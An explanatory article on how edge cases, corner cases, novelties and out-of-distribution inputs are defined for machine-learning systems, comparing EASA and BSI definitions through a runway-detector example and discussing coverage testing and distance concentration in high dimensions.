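# Defining edge cases, corner cases and out-of-distribution inputs in high-dimensional data

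## What the terms mean when an input is a few measured quantities

An edge case is an input that is extreme or rare on one parameter, for example a temperature close to the limit of what a sensor can measure. A corner case is an input that is unusual on two or more parameters together. The words come from geometry. If two quantities each have a minimum and a maximum, the permitted pairs of values fill a rectangle. An input with one quantity at its limit lies on an edge, and an input with both at their limits lies in a corner. The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) comes from statistics and describes an input from a different source than the comparison data, which are usually the model's training data.

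Software testers and regulators of cars and aircraft use these terms because good results on ordinary inputs are weak evidence about unusual ones. Unusual inputs are also hard to collect. *Introducing Edge Cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021) illustrates this with German accident statistics for 2016, which show one death for every 226 million km of driving. The average driver in Germany covered 13,341 km a year and would need about 17,000 years to drive that far, so test drives will seldom produce the events that matter most.

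The definitions suit systems with a few measured inputs. They are much harder to apply to an image or a sound recording, where thousands of numbers describe one input and hardly any of them is meaningful on its own.

### Basic concepts

The input space is the set of all inputs a model could receive, each written as a list of numbers. Its dimension is the length of that list. A thermostat that reads one temperature has a one-dimensional input space, which is a line. The input space has two dimensions for a weather station that measures temperature and humidity, and 3,072 for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, because each pixel needs three numbers.

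A distribution assigns a probability to each region of the input space. If 30% of the thermostat's readings over a year fall between 18 and 20 degrees, that interval has a probability of 0.3. Density is the probability per unit of volume around a point. On a line, volume is length, so the same interval has an average density of 0.15 per degree. An exact value of a continuous quantity, such as 19.0372 degrees, has a probability of practically zero, so measuring how rare a value is requires either choosing an interval around it or using the density.

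The support of a distribution is the region in which it can produce inputs. The support for relative humidity at a ground station runs from 0 to about 100%, so a reading of 300% suggests a broken instrument. The operational design domain (ODD) is a region whose limits people choose. It consists of the stated conditions, with their ranges and distributions, under which the designers intend a machine-learning component to work. The makers of a delivery robot might state an ODD of dry pavements, daylight and temperatures from 0 to 35 degrees. Rain would be outside that ODD even though it is within the support of the weather.

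### Boundary-value testing

The oldest practical use of these ideas is boundary-value testing, in which a tester concentrates on the ends of a permitted range. Suppose a program should accept visibility readings from 1.0 to 10.0 km, in steps of 0.1, and reject everything else. The tester tries 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 at the lower end, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 at the upper end, and one ordinary value such as 5.0.

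Faults are concentrated at the ends of the range because programmers have to write special code there. The program must compare each reading with 1.0. If a programmer types "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", the program wrongly rejects 1.0 but handles every other reading correctly. A tester who picked one of the 91 permitted readings at random would have a 1 in 91 chance of finding the mistake. A loop may also run one time too many or too few. Two programmers may disagree about whether a specification that permits readings "from 1 km" includes 1 km itself. Storage limits can cause faults too, since a single byte can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, and in many programs adding 1 to 255 gives 0. Readings between the ends, such as 4.0 and 7.0, pass through the same instructions, so a correct result for one is good evidence about the other.

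With two parameters, a tester can vary one while keeping the other at an ordinary value. Testing six boundary values for each parameter, plus one case with both at ordinary values, takes 13 tests. These find faults that a single parameter triggers. Finding faults that appear only when the two parameters interact requires testing combinations. With seven values for each parameter, testing every combination takes 49 tests, including the corners of the rectangle formed by the two parameters' ranges.

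This reasoning applies only partly to machine learning. A trained model contains no comparison that a programmer wrote at 1.0 km, so the usual reason to expect a fault there is gone. But training examples are often scarce near the ends of a range, which gives a model little opportunity to learn from them. This scarcity probably explains why machine learning definitions use rare values, while testers of ordinary software refer to extreme ones.

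### Two sets of definitions, one runway detector

One example is a runway detector, a model that marks the runway in camera images taken during a landing approach. Its designers describe each approach by two parameters, visibility in kilometres and the sun's angle above the horizon in degrees, so each approach is a point on a two-dimensional graph. All figures for the detector are illustrative.

The ODD covers visibility from 1 to 10 km, where 10 stands for 10 km or more, and a sun height from 0 to 60 degrees. When the sun is lower than 2 degrees, visibility must also be at least 3 km. Anything that occurs in fewer than 1% of approaches counts as rare. In the training data, visibility was below 2 km in 0.8% of approaches and the sun was below 5 degrees in 0.9%, so both conditions were rare. Visibility between 2 and 4 km was fairly common, at 12% of approaches, and so was a sun above 40 degrees,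 at 25%. If these two conditions varied independently, they would coincide in 3% of approaches. They coincided in only 0.3%, because morning mist usually clears before the sun has climbed that high.

The second issue of *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines the terms in its glossary. An edge case is a situation in which the value of a given operational design domain (ODD) parameter is rare in that parameter's distribution. A corner case involves at least two parameters and "occurs rarely on all of these parameters". A corner case that is not part of the component's intended function, and so lies outside the ODD, is an infeasible corner case. An outlier is data outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. Points inside the ODD that are neither edge nor corner cases count, with minor exceptions,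 as nominal. These definitions may well shape future law, because EASA has made the second issue the basis of its rulemaking on AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency put a first proposal out for consultation and planned another for 2026.

The British Standards Institution's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary for automated road vehicles, defines an edge case as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario" and a corner case as a "rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values". "Independent" most naturally means that each value can vary separately from the others, and it is read that way here. The definitions quoted are from the 2023 version, which the institution withdrew in March 2025. Its successor is the sixth version,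 *Connected and automated mobility (CAM) vocabulary*.

Six approaches show how the two sets of definitions compare when the road vocabulary is carried over to a runway.

| Approach | Visibility | Sun height | European aviation term | British road-vehicle term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 km | 30° | nominal | neither |
| B | 1.5 km | 30° | edge case | edge case |
| C | 1.5 km | 4° | corner case | corner case |
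| D | 3 km | 50° | nominal | corner case |
| E | 0.6 km | 30° | outlier | edge case |
| F | 1.5 km | 1° | infeasible corner case | corner case |

The important disagreement is over approach D, a misty midday. Both values are common and only their combination is rare. BSI counts that as a corner case, but EASA requires a rare value on each parameter, so it counts D as nominal even though only about 3 approaches in 1,000 resemble it. The label matters because EASA asks applicants to identify edge and corner cases in preparation for work on the model's stability, and a nominal input could be left out of that work. EASA does have another method that would find D. To check whether a data set is complete, it suggests dividing the input space into boxes along the operating parameters and counting the data points in each. D's box would be nearly empty, so a team would discover it as a gap in the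 data.

Approaches E and F differ for another reason. BSI limits its terms to what is plausible, and fog with a visibility of 600 m is plausible. EASA limits the component's job to the ODD, so the system should recognise E and F as outside its competence. F also meets the definition of an outlier if one reads the extra restriction as narrowing the visibility range when the sun is low. The European terms therefore overlap, and a team that wants exactly one label per input has to add its own order of precedence.

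The apparent agreement on approach B does not hold if the British wording is read literally, because B and every other edge case then also count as corner cases. A pair of values can never occur more often than the rarer of the two, so the frequency of the pair in B is also below 1%. BSI clearly did not intend this, because its notes contrast the two terms. But the note under "edge case" describes a corner case as a "combination of rare but plausible parameter values", which resembles the European rule and would exclude D.

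Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, report a third rule, proposed by Vater and colleagues, in which an edge case has one parameter at its boundary and a corner case combines values that are each normal. Their example of a corner case is moderate rain on a curved road in dense traffic, with sudden braking. The first version of the British definition, preserved in BSI's *Corner case* (2020), similarly required each value to be within the system's capabilities and only the combination to be rare and challenging. Under this rule D is a corner case and C is not, which is the reverse of the European result. Someone who reads that a system "passed its corner cases" therefore needs to know which rule the testers followed.

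The 1% threshold is also a choice. EASA's definition refers to low representation and BSI's to rarity, but neither gives a number. Rahmani and colleagues argue that thresholds depend on the particular vehicle, its ODD and the organisation's safety objectives. The width of the intervals matters just as much, because almost every value would have been rare if the designers had counted approaches in 10-metre steps of visibility.

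### Inputs that the two numbers cannot identify

Three more of the European terms apply to inputs that could all have the same coordinates as approach A, 8 km and 30 degrees.

One is the inlier, a value that wrongly lies inside the ODD because of a data management error. EASA's example is a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit recorded as Celsius. For the runway detector, a misplaced decimal point could turn a visibility of 0.8 km into 8 km. An approach that belonged outside the ODD would then look ordinary, which is why such errors are difficult to find.

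A novelty is data that lie inside the ODD as currently described, but would lie outside a proper description, which would have at least one more parameter. For example, snow can cover the runway markings without changing visibility or sun height, so an approach to a white runway can have the same coordinates as approach A. The remedy is to revise the ODD, perhaps by adding the state of the runway surface and deciding whether the detector must cope with snow. In driving, Rahmani and colleagues mention the arrival of e-scooters as a novelty, in Vater's sense of something new to the environment. E-scooters soon became common in many cities, so a novelty does not always stay rare.

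The last term, out-of-distribution data, is defined by EASA as data sampled from a different distribution than the training set. Data from another time or environment are likely to qualify. If the designers trained the detector at an airport in southern Spain and an airline then uses it in northern Norway in winter, the sun will be low on far more of the approaches. Some approaches will still have 8 km of visibility, and in spring some will have the sun at 30 degrees. Those two values could come from either airport. The term describes the distribution that data come from, which can rarely be determined from a single point, but a few hundred points from the new airport would show the shift clearly.

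### Four meanings of the same words

People may call an input an edge case because it is extreme, rare, at a boundary between two behaviours, or likely to cause a failure. In the program that checks visibility readings, a reading of 1.0 km has all four properties. It is the lowest permitted reading, few approaches produce it, the program's response changes there from rejection to acceptance, and a wrong comparison in the code would cause a failure there. This may be why the term came to cover all four. In the runway detector, an input can have one of these properties without the others.

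Extreme values are easy to distinguish from rare ones. A visibility of 10 km is at the limit of the ODD but is very common, since every clear day produces it. A rare value can also be in the middle of a range. If the flights that collected the training data were in the early morning and around noon, the data may contain few approaches with the sun at 25 degrees and many with it lower or higher.

A boundary between two behaviours can lie anywhere in an input's range. Suppose the camera switches to a shorter exposure when the sun is above 15 degrees. Heights of 14.9 and 15.1 degrees are neither extreme nor rare, but the camera treats them differently, so a boundary-value tester would choose both.

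A definition by failure is the least tied to the parameters. Glare from a wet runway might make the detector fail at 8 km and 30 degrees, while a thin mist at sunrise might cause it no trouble. Failure also depends on the equipment. A participant in a 2021 workshop pointed out that an edge case for lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not be one for radar (Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues, 2021, *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases*). An input can therefore be classified by failure only with respect to a particular system.

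Published definitions mix these meanings. The same workshop discussed a German industry specification, DIN SAE SPEC 91381, which defines an edge case as a scenario where extreme values, or even the mere presence of a parameter, challenge the system's capabilities. This definition combines extremeness with the likelihood of failure. The French government document *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* distinguishes three notions behind "edge" scenarios: the limits of the field of use, extreme severity, and a frequency too low to measure. Severity adds another meaning, the consequences of an event. Rahmani and colleagues quote a definition by Koopman and colleagues in which an edge case must be rare but still occur often enough across a full fleet to be a problem, which sets both an upper and a lower limit on frequency. Rahmani and colleagues would call a strange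 object far from the road an anomaly but not an edge case, because it poses no difficulty for the vehicle.

The version history in BSI's *Edge case* (2022) shows that the definition changed within half a year. The first version, from January 2020, described a scenario in which "extreme or rare conditions" challenge the system. By June 2020, the definition mentioned only a rare but plausible value. This made the term easier to apply before a system exists, because a team can count values without running anything. However, edge cases now include rare inputs that aren't difficult for any system.

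### Four conditions

The two sets of definitions can classify the six approaches because the runway example satisfies four conditions.

The axes of the ODD are named quantities such as "visibility", which a pilot and an engineer both understand, so they can discuss whether it belongs in the ODD. The blue value of one pixel in the detector's camera image also has a minimum and a maximum, but nobody can learn anything from a zero there. EASA accepts that some parameters for computer vision need to be defined semantically, and warns that simple quantities such as brightness might describe images too shallowly. For example, it considers it impossible to codify every possible background.

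The values on each axis also have an order, without which no value would be extreme or next to a boundary. Runway surfaces, for example, have no such order. "Dry", "wet" and "gravel" can each be common or rare, but none is the largest. Order also lets a team group neighbouring readings, so that data collected at a visibility of 1.48 km can serve as evidence about 1.52 km.

Identifying edge cases requires knowing the ranges or frequencies of the measured quantities. Ranges are enough to find extreme values, and a specification may supply them. Finding rare values requires frequencies for the approaches the aircraft will fly. EASA calls obtaining reliable information about such distributions one of the major difficulties in judging whether a data set is complete, and expects most assessments to need extensive expert judgement. If the data collectors avoided bad weather, fog will look rarer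 in the data than it is, and what counts as an edge case will partly depend on when they chose to fly.

Finally, the combinations must be few enough to list. Ten intervals for visibility and ten for sun height give 100 boxes. A team with 10,000 recorded approaches has 100 per box on average. It can go through the empty boxes with a pilot, decide which are plausible, and fly or simulate those. Each additional parameter with ten intervals multiplies the number of boxes by ten.

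## Rare values and rare combinations as parameters multiply

Each added parameter gives an input another chance to have a rare value. It also multiplies the number of possible combinations, so each combination becomes less likely. With a hundred independent parameters, nearly every input is a corner case.

### Rare values

Suppose an input has *d* independent coordinates, each uniformly distributed over its range. A value is rare if it lies in the lowest or highest 5% of that range, so each coordinate has a 10% chance of being rare. The chance that an input has no rare values is 0.9^*d*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^*d*. The chance of exactly one is *d* × 0.1 × 0.9^(*d*−1), so the chance of at least two is 1 − 0.9^*d* − *d* × 0.1 × 0.9^(*d*−1).

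| Coordinates | At least one rare value | At least two rare values | Average number of rare values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.97% | 10 |
| 3,072 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 307 |

Under EASA's definition, a corner case must have rare values on at least two parameters. With 2 coordinates, 1 input in 100 is a corner case. With 100 coordinates, all but about 3 inputs in 10,000 are corner cases. Only about 1 input in 38,000 has ordinary values on all 100 coordinates, which EASA would call nominal.

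A stricter threshold for "rare" helps only until the number of coordinates grows. To keep the share of inputs with any rare value at 10%, a team with 100 coordinates would have to count only about 1 value in 1,000 on each coordinate as rare. With 3,072 coordinates, it would be 1 in 29,000. Estimating such a strict threshold takes a lot of data, since a sample of 29,000 inputs contains on average one value that rare on each coordinate.

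The team could instead count the rare values in each input. With 100 coordinates, the average is 10, and only about 0.2% of inputs have 20 or more. This count singles out unusual inputs, but it no longer identifies two conditions, such as fog and a low sun, that an engineer could reproduce in a test.

### Rare combinations

BSI defines a corner case by the rarity of the combination, so each value in it may be common. Forty independent yes-or-no conditions, each true half the time, have 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) equally likely combinations. No single value is rare, so none of these inputs is an edge or corner case under EASA's rule, but all of them are corner cases under BSI's because each combination has a probability of about 1 in 1.1 trillion. With the 1% threshold from the runway example, seven such conditions are enough to make every input a corner case, since each of the 128 combinations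 has a probability of about 0.8%.

Any particular sequence of forty fair coin tosses is as improbable as forty heads in a row. Forty heads stands out because people group the other sequences together as "mixed". Likewise, calling a combination of values rare is informative only after somebody has decided which combinations to group together, or how many conditions to consider at once.

### What dependence changes

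Real measurements depend on each other, which changes how rare values are spread over the inputs but not their average number per input, which stays at 10% of the number of coordinates. If 100 coordinates are all copies of one measurement, 10% of inputs have 100 rare values and the rest have none. If they are 10 independent measurements with 10 copies of each, 65% of inputs have at least one rare value. The same 65% have at least two, because the rare values occur in groups of 10.

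Dependence can also keep rare values from occurring together. Suppose every input has a rare value in exactly one of 10 coordinates, and that coordinate varies from input to input. Every input is then an edge case, and none is a corner case.

When conditions depend strongly on one another, a few combinations are common and most are impossible. If 5 of the 40 conditions determine the other 35, only 32 combinations can occur. Each appears in about 3% of inputs, so none is rare by the 1% rule. Weaker dependence can make a combination rarer than it would be if the conditions were independent, as with the misty midday in the runway example.

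How close a data set is to the independent case therefore depends on how many of its coordinates vary separately, which may be far fewer than the total.

### Why a pixel makes a poor axis

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so rare values tend to occur together. In a collection of mostly daytime images, a photograph taken at dusk may have unusually low values on most of its 3,072 coordinates. Counting rare values would rank it among the strangest images in the collection, even though dusk is an ordinary condition.

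A more basic difficulty is that the same value in the same pixel can come from different things in different images. A visibility of 1.5 km means the same on every approach, but a blue value of 40 in the pixel at row 12, column 20 may come from asphalt in one image, a cloud's shadow in the next and a hangar roof in a third. If the camera turns slightly, the picture shifts by a pixel and nearly every pixel value can change, although the runway is the same. Bright sky often drives a pixel to its maximum of 255, so this extreme value may be one of the most common in the collection.

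A dangerous input can also have an ordinary value on every coordinate. If a grey lorry stands on a grey runway, each pixel it covers may have a shade that the same pixel has in thousands of other images. Only the pattern the pixels form together reveals the lorry. A search for rare pixel values would therefore miss it, although it would flag the dusk lighting.

### Describing inputs by a short list of parameters

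The main remedy is to describe each input by a few quantities that people understand. For the runway detector, the operational design domain (ODD) reduces each image to visibility and sun height. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out a way to do this for aircraft systems. Its method starts from the parameters, whereas car developers usually build an ODD from driving scenarios.

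Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as air temperature and, for optical sensors, brightness and blur. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as its altitude and pitch angle. System health parameters define which faults the system must handle, such as a failed sensor.

A data point's category, such as nominal, edge case or outlier, depends on which part of the system the team is judging. In one example, a component works during take-off at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the speed of sound) and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Take-off data from below sea level are too scarce for training, so the model inside the component has a narrower operational design domain (ODD) that starts at sea level. A data point at Mach 0.1 and sea level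 is therefore an edge case for the model but nominal for the component.

Like software testers, Kaakai and colleagues define edge and corner cases by extreme values. Read literally, their definition of a corner case requires only one extreme parameter, so every edge case would also be a corner case. But they place feasible corner cases at the vertices of the ODD, where two or more limits usually meet. Under this definition, most inputs are not corner cases even with many parameters, because a continuous quantity is almost never exactly at its limit. The number of corners to test in a box-shaped ODD still doubles with each added parameter, from 4 with two parameters to 1,024 with ten and about 1.1 trillion with forty. Some of these corners are infeasible, such as zero speed at 15,000 feet, because in their example they assume there are no runways at that altitude.

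### Covering combinations a few at a time

Testers of ordinary software face the same growth, and one way they handle it is *t*-way combinatorial coverage, which Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have done much to develop. A set of tests has 2-way coverage if, for every pair of parameters, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. 3-way coverage requires the same for every set of three parameters. The method relies on the assumption that a few coinciding conditions are enough to trigger most faults.

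Suppose mist, a wet runway and a low sun can each be present or absent. Testing every combination takes eight landing approaches, but four are enough for 2-way coverage.

| Test | Mist | Wet runway | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. But no test combines all three conditions, so the tests would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

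The saving is much larger with 40 yes-or-no conditions. They form 780 pairs with four combinations each, so there are 3,120 combinations to cover instead of 1.1 trillion, and nine tests are enough:

- In the first test, every condition is absent, which covers the "neither" combination for every pair.
- Each condition is present in five of the other eight tests, and no two conditions share the same five. There are 56 ways to choose five tests out of eight, so there are enough for 40 conditions.
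- Any two choices of five out of eight overlap, so some test has both conditions present.
- The two choices also differ, so some test has only the first condition and another has only the second.

The method works only with parameters that are worth combining. If the parameters are pixels, for example, a large set of random noise images would have higher 2-way coverage than an equally large set of photographs. One test per combination is also weaker evidence for a trained model than for an ordinary program, because a detector may find the runway on one wet, misty approach and miss it on another.

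### What EASA's research project found

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project commissioned by EASA, examines how a developer could show that a data set is complete, meaning that it sufficiently covers the whole ODD. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, which is how closely the data's distribution matches that of real operation. None of the methods it tested, on images, speech and tables of numbers, could isolate even some of these factors. The methods helped to structure an assessment, but their results were imprecise and experts had to interpret them.

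The MLEAP Consortium found little or no published work that explicitly addressed completeness for high-dimensional data, and its own experiments on numerical representations of speech gave no helpful results. It also warned that developers cannot always know many of the relevant features of such data in advance, and very often cannot identify them afterwards either. The ODD is hard to write when these features are unknown.

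One method in the report, by Asudeh and colleagues, searches a data set for missing combinations. It flags a combination when too few examples meet all of its conditions, but enough would if any one condition were dropped. In 10,000 approaches with the runway detector's frequencies, about 1,200 would have visibility between 2 and 4 km, 2,500 would have a sun above 40 degrees, and 30 would have both. If the team requires at least 100 examples, the method flags this combination, a misty midday, as a gap. The consortium considered the method one of the most exhaustive tools for data with a few categories, but impractical for text or images.

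The consortium found no agreed definition of corner cases in the literature and adopted EASA's. It noted that a corner case can stop being one when developers add enough examples of it to the training and validation data. However, the data then no longer match the frequencies in real operation, so a team has to compromise between covering rare cases and keeping the data set representative.

### Counting the boxes for a collision-avoidance system

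Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, proposed a way to turn completeness into a number. They applied it to VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots on climbing or descending to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe each encounter:

| Variable | Intervals or values at first | After simplification |
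|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 | 1 |
| **Boxes in total** | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

The simplification gave two variables a single interval each. The other aircraft flew level in the scenarios considered, and the previous advisory does not describe the geometry of the encounter.

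The team then removed the boxes it thought could not lead to a near collision. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute covers at most about 530 feet in 10 seconds. The team counted a vertical separation under 100 feet as a conflict, so with 10 seconds left it ignored altitude differences above roughly 630 feet. It also ignored encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. These two rules cut the number of boxes from 192,000 to 76,416.

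The team compared the boxes with 1.97 million recorded states from its earlier simulations. These states occupied 6,455 of all 192,000 boxes (3.36%) and 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 (2.62%). Coverage was low because the earlier simulations weren't designed for it. The useful result is the list of 74,415 empty boxes, which the team can turn into new scenarios.

Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that their study is a proof of concept on a deliberately compact set of parameters. Most of the reduction came from the two single-interval variables, and relatively little came from the physics. A box counts as covered regardless of the previous advisory, and separating the nine possible previous advisories again would increase the number of boxes from 76,416 to 687,744. The team did not need the step intended for larger ODDs, which merges related parameters such as the type and intensity of precipitation.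 The study also counts a box as covered after a single data point, which shows that somebody tested the region but not that the model behaves correctly there.

The physics of flight supplied the limits in this case. For parameters with only a statistical relationship, the method lets a team drop combinations of negligible probability if the regulator agrees. This could exclude corner cases, which in BSI's sense are also improbable combinations. The team would need a way to distinguish combinations of negligible probability from rare ones, and both may appear as empty boxes in sparse data.

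### The parameter that nobody listed

VerticalCAS computes its advice from the variables used in the study. The runway detector instead receives an image, which visibility and sun height only summarise. Anything they omit can vary freely inside every box, which is how EASA's novelties arise, such as the approach to a snow-covered runway.

Suppose the team has 10,000 approaches, 100 in each of its 100 boxes. Its coverage is 100%, and would be even if none of the approaches had snow. Another 10,000 approaches without snow would double the number in each box but still leave the team with no data on snow.

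In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, the missing parameter is air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number on a hot day. If the ODD lists only Mach number and altitude, a model trained on data from cooler conditions may respond inappropriately to a reading that looks nominal. Their diagram shows the model confusing Mach 0.3 with Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet. The size of that gap can only be illustrative, because it would require a 78% rise in absolute temperature at a constant airspeed.

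A monitor may be unable to detect such inputs during operation. Kaakai and colleagues reason that if the designers had known what to measure, they would have put it on the list. Sometimes the model's output leaves its permitted range, which reveals the problem. Otherwise, engineers discover novelties during testing, ODD validation or service.

Adding the missing parameter to the ODD removes the novelty that prompted the change, but it also multiplies the number of boxes. If the team adds runway surface with the values dry, wet, snow and ice, it can see that the boxes for snow are empty and knows what data to collect. But there are now 400 boxes, so the 10,000 approaches average 25 per box. Three more parameters with ten intervals each, such as crosswind, runway slope and wear of the markings, bring the total to 400,000 boxes, of which the 10,000 approaches can fill at most 2.5%. Adding parameters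 also makes an input more likely to contain at least one rare value. If six independent parameters each have a 10% chance of a rare value, 47% of inputs have at least one.

The growth is much slower with 2-way coverage, since these six parameters have only 1,200 pairs of values to cover. That makes a longer list practical, but the tests still cover only what is on the list.

EASA does not prescribe a method for drawing up the list, so how detailed to make it is partly a matter of judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) develops a step-by-step procedure and tries it on a collision-avoidance system. The paper reports a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same use. A systematic procedure can evidently improve on earlier lists, but greater detail does not prove that a list is complete.

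The input itself may still contain the missing information. Snow on the runway changes a large part of the camera image, so comparing whole images with the training images could reveal the snow even if nobody had thought to list it as a parameter.

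## Distance from the data and the boundary around it

A team can compare whole inputs without listing any parameters by treating each input as a point in the input space. An input is then unusual if it is far from the training data or outside the boundary around that data. On a two-dimensional graph, both definitions agree fairly well with what people see. With thousands of coordinates, most distances can become nearly equal, and almost every new input falls outside the boundary.

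### Why distances become nearly equal

The usual distance between two inputs is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Suppose an input has 3,072 independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). For two random inputs, the squared difference on one coordinate is 2 on average, so the sum is about 6,144 and the distance is about 78. Large and small differences mostly balance out in the sum, so the distance varies by only about 1 from pair to pair.

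Among 50,000 inputs in two dimensions, the farthest from another given input is typically several hundred times as far away as the nearest. In 3,072 dimensions, the nearest is about 75 away and the farthest about 82.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general theorem about this effect. Let *D* be the distance from a new point to a random data point in *m* dimensions, and let *p* be any positive constant. The condition is that the variance of *D*^*p* divided by its own average tends to zero as *m* grows:

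Var(*D*^*p* / E[*D*^*p*]) → 0

In other words, the spread of the distances becomes negligible compared with their size. For a fixed number of data points, the gap between the farthest and the nearest, divided by the nearest distance, then tends to zero:

(*D*max − *D*min) / *D*min → 0 (in probability)

The coordinates don't have to be independent. In one example that meets the condition, each coordinate is a new random number plus half of the previous coordinate, so all of them are correlated. Beyer and colleagues also ran simulations with a million data points. With independent coordinates, the farthest point was around 10 million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only 4 times as far in 20 dimensions. The results for the correlated data were almost the same.

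The condition fails if all coordinates are copies of one number, because the points then lie on a line. In another simulation, two underlying numbers determined up to 100 coordinates, and the contrast stayed at the level of one- or two-dimensional data.

### When distance still reveals an unusual input

Beyer and colleagues were interested in database searches, where a user wants the stored item most similar to a query. The nearest item is a poor answer if nearly all the others are equally near. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* treats this as a more fundamental problem than search speed.

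Detecting an unusual input requires comparing its distance from the data with the distances that are normal for such data. If normal distances vary very little, a small increase is noticeable. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, the normal variation is about 1.

| Change to a random input | Average distance to the data | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | |
| One coordinate shifted by 5 | 78.5 | 0.2 |
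| Ten coordinates shifted by 5 | 80.0 | 1.6 |
| Every coordinate shifted by 0.5 | 83.1 | 4.8 |

In high dimensions, shifting every coordinate by half a standard deviation moves an input clearly away from the data, even though the shift is unremarkable on any single coordinate. Shifting just one coordinate by 5 standard deviations makes the input an extreme edge case but barely changes its overall distance from the data.

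In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* (2012), Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel responded to the concentration results by pointing out that distances keep their contrast when many coordinates carry a signal, and lose it when irrelevant coordinates mask the signal. In the third row of the table, measuring only the ten shifted coordinates would increase the distance from about 4.5 to 16.4, making the shift obvious, but the team would have to know which ten to measure.

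Dependence between coordinates can also preserve contrast. Durrant and Kabán's *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* proved the theorem's converse, which identifies when neighbours remain meaningful in any number of dimensions. The paper applied it to linear latent variable models, in which hidden quantities and random noise produce the coordinates. Suppose each coordinate is the sum of an image's overall brightness and its own noise, with a standard deviation of 1. Two equally bright images are about 78 apart, and two whose brightness differs by 2 are about 136 apart. Adding more coordinates of the same kind does not change the ratio between these distances.

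In real data, the contrast between near and far points can vary from query to query. Beyer and colleagues examined about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers that summarised its colours. The contrast was considerable for most queries, but weak for the 15% in which at least half of the images were within three times the distance of the nearest one.

They also pointed out that clusters help when the new point falls inside one, because the other points in that cluster are then clearly nearer than everything else. If the new point falls outside every cluster, the clusters may all be almost equally far away. Distance can then show that the input is unlike anything in the data, but not what it most resembles.

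### The choice of norm

The Euclidean distance belongs to a family of distances called *p*-norms, which raise each difference to the power *p*, add the results and take the *p*-th root. The Euclidean distance has *p* = 2, and the Manhattan distance, which adds the differences, has *p* = 1.

Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim compared these norms in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (2001) and found that the gap between the farthest and nearest points changes with the number of dimensions *d* roughly as *d*^(1/*p* − 1/2). The gap grows for the Manhattan distance (*p* = 1), stays about constant for the Euclidean distance (*p* = 2) and shrinks for higher values of *p*. They therefore favoured low values of *p*, including fractions below 1.

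However, the distances also grow, as *d*^(1/*p*). With independent coordinates, the gap as a share of the distance shrinks as 1/√*d* for any fixed *p*. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, the typical variation is 1.4% of the Manhattan distance and 1.3% of the Euclidean distance, so changing the norm gains very little. The choice of *p* matters more for which points count as unusual, because a low *p* gives more weight to small differences on many coordinates and a high *p* to a large difference on a few.

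### Pixel distance is not similarity

Even with perfect contrast, a distance computed from pixel values would often rank images in the wrong order. For example, a 32 by 32 colour image might show a dark runway with a bright vertical line one pixel wide. On a scale from 0 to 1, the runway pixels are 0.2 and the line pixels are 0.8 in all three colours.

| Change to the image | Euclidean distance from the original |
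|---|---|
| A lorry of 3 by 3 pixels appears, with value 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Every pixel becomes brighter by 0.1 | 5.5 |
| The line disappears | 5.9 |
| The line moves one pixel sideways | 8.3 |
| The line moves ten pixels sideways | 8.3 |

Shifting the line puts the image farther from the original than removing the line does, because a shift changes 64 pixels (32 lose the line and 32 others gain it) and removal changes only 32. Once the old and new positions no longer overlap, moving the line farther doesn't change the distance. The lorry changes the distance least, although it matters most to a landing aircraft.

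Koopman's essay on self-driving cars, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes a similar problem using two scenes with a person and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed sign, and the car may drive on once the person has crossed. In the other, a construction worker holds the sign, and the car must wait until the worker turns it to "slow". The essential difference, whether the pole is fixed in the ground, may affect only a few pixels.

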